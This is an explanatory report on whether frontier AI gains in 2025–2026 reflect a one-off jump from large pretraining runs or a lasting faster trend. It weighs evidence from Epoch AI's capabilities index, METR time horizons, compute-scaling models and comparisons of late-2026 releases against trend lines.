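# Whether frontier AI progress in 2025–2026 is a one-off jump from larger pretraining runs or a lasting faster trend

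## The question and the measures used to answer it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release new ones every few months, and researchers track their progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The frontier on a given date is the best score that any released model has reached by then. Forecasters plot the frontier over time and extend the trend line to estimate what models will be able to do in a year or two.

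In 2026 several models scored above the trend line: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Two explanations fit these scores. The developers may have carried out unusually large training runs, which raise the score once. After such a one-off jump, progress either slows until the old trend line catches up (a temporary lead) or continues at the old rate from a higher level (a lasting step). Alternatively, the rate of progress may have risen for good (a faster trend). One reason to take a faster trend seriously is that AI systems now do part of the research behind their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

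A one-off jump and a faster trend can produce the same score on the day a model comes out, but they lead to very different capabilities two years later. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a faster trend will expect too much of the models of 2028, and one who makes the opposite mistake will leave too little time to prepare for them. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what goes into a model and what the scores measure.

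### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the next batch slightly better.

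Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms and data make training more efficient, so researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A developer that doubles both its training compute and its training efficiency has four times the effective compute.

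In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and training rewards success, which makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. RL is central to the reasoning models that developers have released since September 2024, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. It can raise scores substantially without any new pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

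The last ingredient is the computation a model uses when it answers a question. The same trained model can work briefly or at length, and longer work often gives better answers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the same day as GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each question, and Epoch AI scores the Pro version three points higher. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting and price. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its newest model with Anthropic's on a test of professional work. OpenAI ran GPT-6.2 Astra at a setting called "xhigh" and Fable 5.2 at its maximum. It claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, so the scores alone leave out most of the difference.

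Developers can adjust RL and the compute used to run a model from month to month, but the largest pretraining runs come at longer intervals, mostly for economic reasons. The benefit of pretraining grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute gives a similar improvement, and a run 10% larger than the last is hardly worth its cost. A clear gain requires a run several times larger, which needs more chips in data centres that take a year or more to plan, build and connect to power. The run then occupies those chips for weeks or months. After paying for all this, a developer will usually build several releases on the same pretrained model before starting again.

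A one-off jump is a plausible reading of the 2026 scores because pretraining happens in separate runs. The frontier can still look smooth as long as those runs are of ordinary size and different companies' runs fall at different times. An unusually large run would push the frontier above its trend line without changing the long-run rate. Outsiders can seldom check directly whether this has happened, because developers say little about how they divide their effort. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the model to "advances across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developer intends). That description would fit almost any mixture of the three.

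### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark makes a poor ruler for long-run progress. Early models all score near zero on it, later models all score near 100%, and it separates models well only in the short period between. The ECI gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

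score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that differs from benchmark to benchmark. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves therefore depends on the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The idea resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. In an exam, the formula gives the chance that a pupil answers one question correctly, whereas Ho and colleagues apply it to a whole benchmark.

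If the curve's slope is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Going from three units above the difficulty to four adds only about 3 percentage points, because the model already solves nearly all the tasks. When a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steeper and scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of ability.

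C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their software starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to bring the formula's predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale, because other models were tested on both models' benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any straight-line rise in ability over time is not built in by the method.

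The scale has no natural zero or unit, because only the product α(C − D) affects the predicted score. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves that product unchanged, and so does dividing them all by 10 while multiplying every slope by 10. The data fit all these versions equally well, so researchers have to set the zero and the unit by convention. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, and fixed its slope at 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of June 2024, has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. In Epoch AI's table of 2 September 2026, the two models score exactly 130 and 150 with no margin of error, which suggests that Epoch AI uses them to fix the public scale. The gap of 0.84 units on Ho and colleagues' scale thus corresponds to 20 points on Epoch AI's.

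A rise of 14 points means little on its own, just as a rise of 14 degrees means little without knowing the temperature scale. Comparing rises is safer, and it is how we can tell whether the trend has become faster. If the frontier climbs twice as fast after some date as it did before, that is true on every version of the scale.

The method assumes that the S-curve has the right shape and that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single number is a simplification, and it fits some of their results less well. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. A company that concentrates on skills the index covers well could score higher than it would with a different selection of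 benchmarks.

The estimates are also least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most to this question. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most results there lie on the flat lower end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates how hard those benchmarks are. The margins of error are wide too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

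A high ECI score does not show that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, built largely on its own benchmarks. Points on Anthropic's version are not interchangeable with points on Epoch AI's, even when the numbers are similar.

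### The time horizon

METR's time horizon has a natural unit, which is human working time. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

To find it, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the ECI:

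chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of human time replaces difficulty.

If a model completes 50% of the tasks that take a person two hours and 80% of those that take 30 minutes, its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. These are the times a person needs; the model might finish a two-hour task in five minutes. Measuring time horizons requires tasks long enough for the model to fail at, which take a lot of work to make because someone may have to spend hours or days on each one to find out how long it takes.

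Ho and colleagues checked whether the two measures agree. They took the models that had both an ability estimate and a METR time horizon, fitted a conversion on about 60% of them and tested it on the rest. The correlation was strong (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the conversion came out as

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4.5's ability score of 2.09 converts to a time horizon of about 23 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to about three hours. These are conversions, not METR's own measurements. Adding a fixed amount of ability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. A faster trend should therefore appear as both a steeper line on the ECI and a shorter doubling time in METR's data. If only one measure changed, the cause would more likely be that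 measure's choice of tasks.

### The releases

Twelve releases matter most for the argument.

| Release date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
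| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

Most of the dates up to July 2026 come from Epoch AI's table, which has no entry for Mythos Preview. Comparing that model with the trend therefore requires other measures, such as Anthropic's internal index. The launch date of GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and that of Opus 5.5 from Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). IBTimes UK and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, date GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2, though some accounts put it at about 18 November.

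*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A score for one is therefore usually good evidence about the other, except on tasks that the safeguards block. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use, which links it to the April preview, but did not say whether the two share a pretraining run. Version numbers don't show this either, because a step from 5 to 5.2, or from 6 to 6.2, could come from a new pretraining run, more RL on an existing model, or both.

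## How a one-off jump differs from a faster trend in theory

### Three patterns that start the same way

Over a year or two, frontier scores on the ECI rise roughly along a straight line:

C(t) = C₀ + g·t

C is the frontier score, t is time in years and g is the gain per year. Now let a new model come out at t = 0 and score J points above this line. The three patterns continue as follows:

- **Temporary lead:** C(t) = C₀ + J + s·t, where s is smaller than g. The old line catches up at t = J/(g − s), and from then on C(t) = C₀ + g·t again.
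- **Lasting step:** C(t) = C₀ + J + g·t.
- **Faster trend:** C(t) = C₀ + J + g′·t, where g′ is larger than g.

All three formulas give C₀ + J at t = 0 and differ only in the number that multiplies t.

In a faster trend, the gap J has built up since the rate changed. If the rate rose τ years before the release, then J = (g′ − g)·τ. A score six points above the old line therefore means an extra 12 points a year if the change came six months before the release, and an extra 36 if it came two months before. Estimates of the faster rate depend heavily on the breakpoint, the date at which the analyst lets the fitted line change slope.

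A one-off jump and a faster trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a line two to three times as steep.

### From compute to capability

Each pattern has a natural cause, which is easiest to see if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

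C = k·ln(effective compute) + b

When effective compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm grows by the same amount every year, and the score follows a straight line. Faster compute growth makes the line steeper, while a single increase in compute moves the line up without changing its slope.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly published models, and got an average of 0.168. Models within each generation share their algorithms and data but differ in training compute, so the differences in their ability reflect the effect of compute alone. Ho and colleagues then found that frontier ability rises by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra compute explains. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

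On Epoch AI's public scale, k is about four points, so doubling effective compute adds 2.8 points and a tenfold increase adds 9.2. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it adds 5.5 points a year, and better algorithms and data add another 7.1. The total of 12.6 points a year is close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, so the formula's estimate is at least roughly the right magnitude.

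Suppose a developer now trains a model with five times the compute the trend predicts. The model would score 4 × ln 5 = 6.4 points above the old trend, which would have reached the same score about six months later. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that such a run "brings future capabilities into the present".

If the developer's chip supply really is five times ahead of schedule and keeps growing fourfold a year from there, the jump is a lasting step, and each later model also scores 6.4 points above the old line.

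If the developer instead made one run unusually large, perhaps by using most of its chips for longer than usual, it can't do a larger run until its normal hardware growth catches up. If hardware grows fourfold a year, this takes about 14 months. Better algorithms and data still add 7.1 points a year in the meantime, so progress slows to a little over half its usual rate and the lead shrinks to zero. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that the model's training compute was above trend, in which case later models may improve more slowly as compute returns to trend.

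A faster trend requires compute or efficiency to grow by a larger factor each year than before. The table compares the three patterns, starting from a trend score of 160. The faster trend's new rate is 25.5 points a year, assuming the rate rose six months before the release.

| Time after the release | Old trend | Temporary lead | Lasting step | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 166 | 166 | 166 |
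| 6 months | 166 | 170 | 173 | 179 |
| 1 year | 173 | 174 | 179 | 192 |
| 2 years | 185 | 185 | 192 | 217 |

After six months, the temporary lead and the lasting step differ by only three points, about the margin of error on a single ECI score. By then the faster trend is six points above the lasting step, and after a year it is 13 points above.

Under the formula, doubling the rate of progress requires much more than a single high score might suggest. To gain 25.5 points a year, twice the old rate, the developer would need training compute to grow a hundredfold a year instead of fourfold, or efficiency to improve almost 150-fold instead of sixfold. Even a rate 50% above the old one would require efficiency to improve about 28-fold a year if compute growth stayed the same.

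These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues' values of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the Llama generations, so the gain from a fivefold run could be between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Estimates of efficiency are even less certain. An Epoch AI newsletter article on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

The formula also treats an efficiency gain as equally large at every scale, which may be wrong. In an experiment described in the same article, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of neural network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If recent methods behave the same way, an unusually large run benefits from both the extra compute and a larger efficiency gain, and could land well over 6.4 points above trend without any change in the long-run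 rate.

### Steps inside a smooth trend

A trend that looks smooth over several years can consist entirely of steps. If a developer starts a new pretraining run every 18 months, each run must use eight times as much compute as the last for training compute to grow fourfold a year on average. An eightfold increase alone adds about eight points at once, though RL and other companies' releases make progress at the frontier smoother between runs. Only the part of an increase beyond the usual eightfold counts as a one-off jump.

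Algorithmic progress can be just as uneven. Extrapolating the Transformer experiment to 10²³ FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times over the LSTM. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes matter more at larger scales, so their benefits arrived gradually as developers increased compute, and outsiders could easily have mistaken them for a steady flow of new ideas. Epoch AI cautions that the estimate extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, which used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP.

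Reasoning models are a more recent step that did not come from a large training run. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. o1 did far better on science and mathematics benchmarks without much more training compute.

Whether progress slows after a jump depends on how often new causes of similar size arrive. Finding a one-time cause for the jump does not settle this, because the old trend also came from one-time causes.

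It also matters whose line has jumped. The industry frontier is the highest of several companies' lines:

frontier(t) = the largest of C_A(t), C_B(t), C_C(t), …

If a company is five points behind the leader and gains 6.4 points in one release, the frontier rises by only 1.4 points. Gaps of this size are normal. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or five points on the public scale. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI before Mythos Preview and may just have caught up.

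The leading company also changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines several benchmarks. To measure the industry's progress, we have to compare Fable 5.2 with the best earlier model from any company, because comparing it with Anthropic's previous model would measure only Anthropic's progress.

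A company that improves quickly from a low base does not affect the frontier while it is behind. Once it takes the lead, the frontier rises at that company's rate, and the whole industry seems to have sped up. If the company was improving quickly only because it was copying what its rivals already knew, it will slow down soon after passing them.

### Whether the speed-up since 2024 is itself one-off

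The "old trend" has so far meant that of the last two years, which is already faster than the one before it. When Ho and colleagues allowed the frontier line to change slope once, the best fit put the change in April 2024. The yearly rise in ability nearly doubled at that point, from 0.352 units to 0.689. They point to a similar change in METR's data, where the time horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024.

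Some forecasters regard all of this speed-up as a one-off, because developers could increase RL compute quickly from a very low starting point. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument when reasoning models were less than a year old. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 to reason as it had for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. The RL stage of DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the field was at a "crossover point", where a new method could make big gains quickly because developers were still spending so little on it.

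Growth like this can't last long. Suppose RL starts at a thousandth of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, RL catches up in about 15 months. Raising RL from 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by less than 1%, but raising it from 10% to 100% nearly doubles the total, and the next tenfold increase would multiply it by more than five. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute.

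OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show scores on a mathematics test rising roughly with the logarithm of RL compute. If that holds more widely, the yearly gain from RL is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which RL compute grows that year. When growth slows from 1,000-fold a year during the catch-up to 4-fold a year afterwards, that logarithm falls from 6.9 to 1.4, so RL's yearly contribution to progress would fall by about 80%.

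The result would be a lasting step spread over a year or two. If the time horizon doubles every four months for two years, it grows 64-fold, compared with about 11-fold at the old rate of doubling every seven months. If the old rate then returns, time horizons stay about six times longer than under the old trend, which is a permanent lead of 18 months. During those two years, the data would look exactly the same as they would under a lasting faster trend.

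In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that compute for reinforcement learning (RL) has to rise 10,000-fold to give the same gain as a hundredfold increase in the compute a model uses to answer. Developers could afford such increases only while RL used very little compute. He concludes that most further gains from RL will come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer by orders of magnitude.

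Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. A level that is too expensive to use widely this year may be cheap in a year or two, so higher running costs need not hold progress back for long. This answers the point about cost better than the point about growth, because lower costs make existing capabilities easier to use but don't restore the thousandfold yearly growth in RL.

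A more direct objection is that compute may not have driven the gains. Epoch AI acknowledges that most of the progress in reasoning models could have come from better data or algorithms, in which case progress might continue after compute growth slows. The timing also fits RL imperfectly, since the slope changed in April 2024, five months before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. This is weak evidence, because the estimated date of the change could easily be off by several months.

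By the same argument, if RL kept scaling at the pace of the step from o1 to o3, it should have caught up by about 2026, and progress should then have slowed. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis still found a steeper line for reasoning models, but it fitted one line to the whole period since they appeared, so a slowdown in the last few months of that period would hardly have changed the result.

Even if the catch-up is complete, another source of progress may replace it, most obviously larger pretraining runs, but also AI systems that speed up research. The catch-up argument gives a good reason to expect RL to contribute less. But we can't conclude that total progress will return to its pre-2024 pace unless we also assume that no new source will contribute a similar amount.

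### What happens if compute growth slows

The same reasoning can run forward from a forecast of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that links the growth of METR's time horizon to the growth of compute. It has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency multiplier, so A·C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, experiments produce better algorithms. β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

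If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the second equation requires A^(−β) · E^λ to stay constant. This means that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of total research compute, which gives

growth of time horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

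where ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

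To test this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families, most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

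They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than if the trend simply continued. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays would be even longer.

In this model, a single oversized run lengthens the time horizon once, and only faster growth in compute can speed up the trend. A developer may also gain a temporary lead by moving chips from experiments to a giant training run. This raises C but lowers E, so its algorithms then improve more slowly.

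The possible speed-up of 2024 fits the model less well. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, compute growth should have risen by about 75%. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Both could be true, because Whitfill and colleagues count experiments as well as training, and spending on experiments may have grown faster. Still, Epoch AI's observation casts doubt on using one fixed ratio between compute and progress for the whole period.

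The most important assumption Whitfill and colleagues make is that experimental compute alone limits the search for better algorithms, so additional researchers, human or AI, make no difference. In an appendix they add human researchers, and halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They do not model AI systems that do the research themselves, which rules out by assumption a software-only singularity, a self-sustaining loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. If such a loop began, the trend could speed up even while compute growth slowed, and the model's forecasts would no longer apply.

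## What Epoch's benchmark index shows

The ECI is the best public record for checking whether the rate of progress has changed, because it puts more than three years of frontier releases on one scale. Frontier scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and kept up that pace until at least the summer of 2026. Models released in November 2026 scored about six points above this faster trend, although part of that gap may come from changes in how Epoch AI estimates the scores.

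### The April 2026 study

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has to write working machine-learning code

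It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time, and the software adjusts the other letters to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with a breakpoint | One line, or two joined at a date | Changes once at most |
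| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + b·eᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a straight line, even when its extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with the later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until it ran out of data. The main test was the average prediction error over the six months after each cut-off.

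Epoch AI repeated the analysis on four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day, which reduces the risk of mistaking a month with many releases for a month of fast progress. Epoch AI also removed data points to see whether a different curve would fit best. Its main conclusions held in all of these tests.

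Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The one-off jump and the two to three times steeper line in the previous section come from this split.

If the exponential or hyperbolic curve had clearly won, that would mean the pace was still rising, and scores far above a straight line would be no surprise. Two straight lines mean that the pace rose once and then held steady. The study can't fully separate these possibilities, because several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The comparison also slightly favours the split, because Epoch AI was writing in 2026, after reasoning models had clearly brought large gains, and no forecaster in June 2024 could have drawn the same dividing line.

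The split doesn't show what caused the speed-up either. Epoch AI points out that developers used more RL, models were allowed more computation to answer, and models began to write out their reasoning, all within the same few months. Any of these changes could have caused it.

### Where the speed-up is missing

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent RL at tasks with such tight limits. If so, progress sped up only on the kinds of tasks developers trained for. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

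The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes them easy to use for RL. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check, such as writing a persuasive report or managing a project.

If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mainly from applying RL to easily checked tasks, the speed-up could be a one-off jump that ends as developers use up the easy gains on those tasks. A speed-up across all kinds of work would be harder to explain this way. The ECI alone can't show which of these happened, because it contains few benchmarks of work that only people can judge.

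Progress is uneven even within the checkable fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the ECI by subject for OpenAI's September 2026 model. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means the model did as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall ECI of 170 would be expected to do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower than GPT-6 Astra overall but three points higher in software engineering.

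### Why Epoch's published rates differ

Epoch AI has published two pairs of growth rates for the ECI. An analysis with data up to December 2025 gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The September 2026 edition gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The pairs differ mostly because the first divides the data by date and the second by model type, and the change from 15 to 14 does not mean that progress slowed.

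For the earlier analysis, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record since December 2021 and fitted two lines joined at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 breakpoint dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest error. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it. Two lines also did better than one on AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

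For the September edition, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 10 non-reasoning models that had set a record in their group, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The two lines overlap in time and don't have to meet.

The early rates differ mainly because the two analyses start at different dates. The analysis by date includes the gain of about seven points from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 a year later. The analysis by type starts with GPT-4, so its early line is flatter.

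The later rates differ because of the jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. Neither line's slope includes this 4.7-point jump. When the lines have to meet, the later line's slope includes the jump, which makes it steeper. The later line also has to start rising before the jump, which may be one reason the best breakpoint falls five months before the first reasoning model.

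Progress may also have sped up before then. In the September table, the non-reasoning frontier rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. A single line at 6 points a year averages over both periods. The evidence is thin, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone covers more than nine points, but it suggests that reasoning models were not the only cause of the speed-up.

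Dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning types is more useful for this report's question because it separates the jump from the change in slope. If the non-reasoning trend had continued, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026, while the reasoning trend had reached 162. The original jump accounts for less than five of the 18 points between them, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

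The pace also held steady within the reasoning period. The frontier rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the next 10 months, to Fable 5, which is about 15 points a year in both cases. Up to June 2026, the ECI shows no sign that progress was speeding up further or that the gains from reasoning models were running out.

The size of the 2024 speed-up is uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data by date, the later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in 90% of cases, and the breakpoint fell between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

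### The 2026 records against the trend

Epoch AI's September fit is a useful test of the autumn models because it uses data from 1 September 2026, before any of them came out. The last model in the fit is Fable 5, and the line continues from there at 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month. The table compares 2026 scores with that line.

| Model | Release | ECI | September line | Gap in points | Gap in months |
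|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, score at release | 3 September | 167 | 165.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, later score | 3 September | 169 | 165.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 174 | 168.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Claude Mythos Preview is missing because it has no ECI score.

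The November models were about five months ahead of the September line, on which the frontier reaches 174 in April 2027. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. If that still holds, a model six points above the line can complete tasks a little more than twice as long as the trend predicts.

Epoch AI also publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. It calculated this by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, each with slightly different scores, and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. The interval for 12 November runs from 164.5 to 174.1, and both November scores lie almost exactly at its upper limit. If the old trend still held, a single record-setting model would have about a one in 20 chance of scoring that high.

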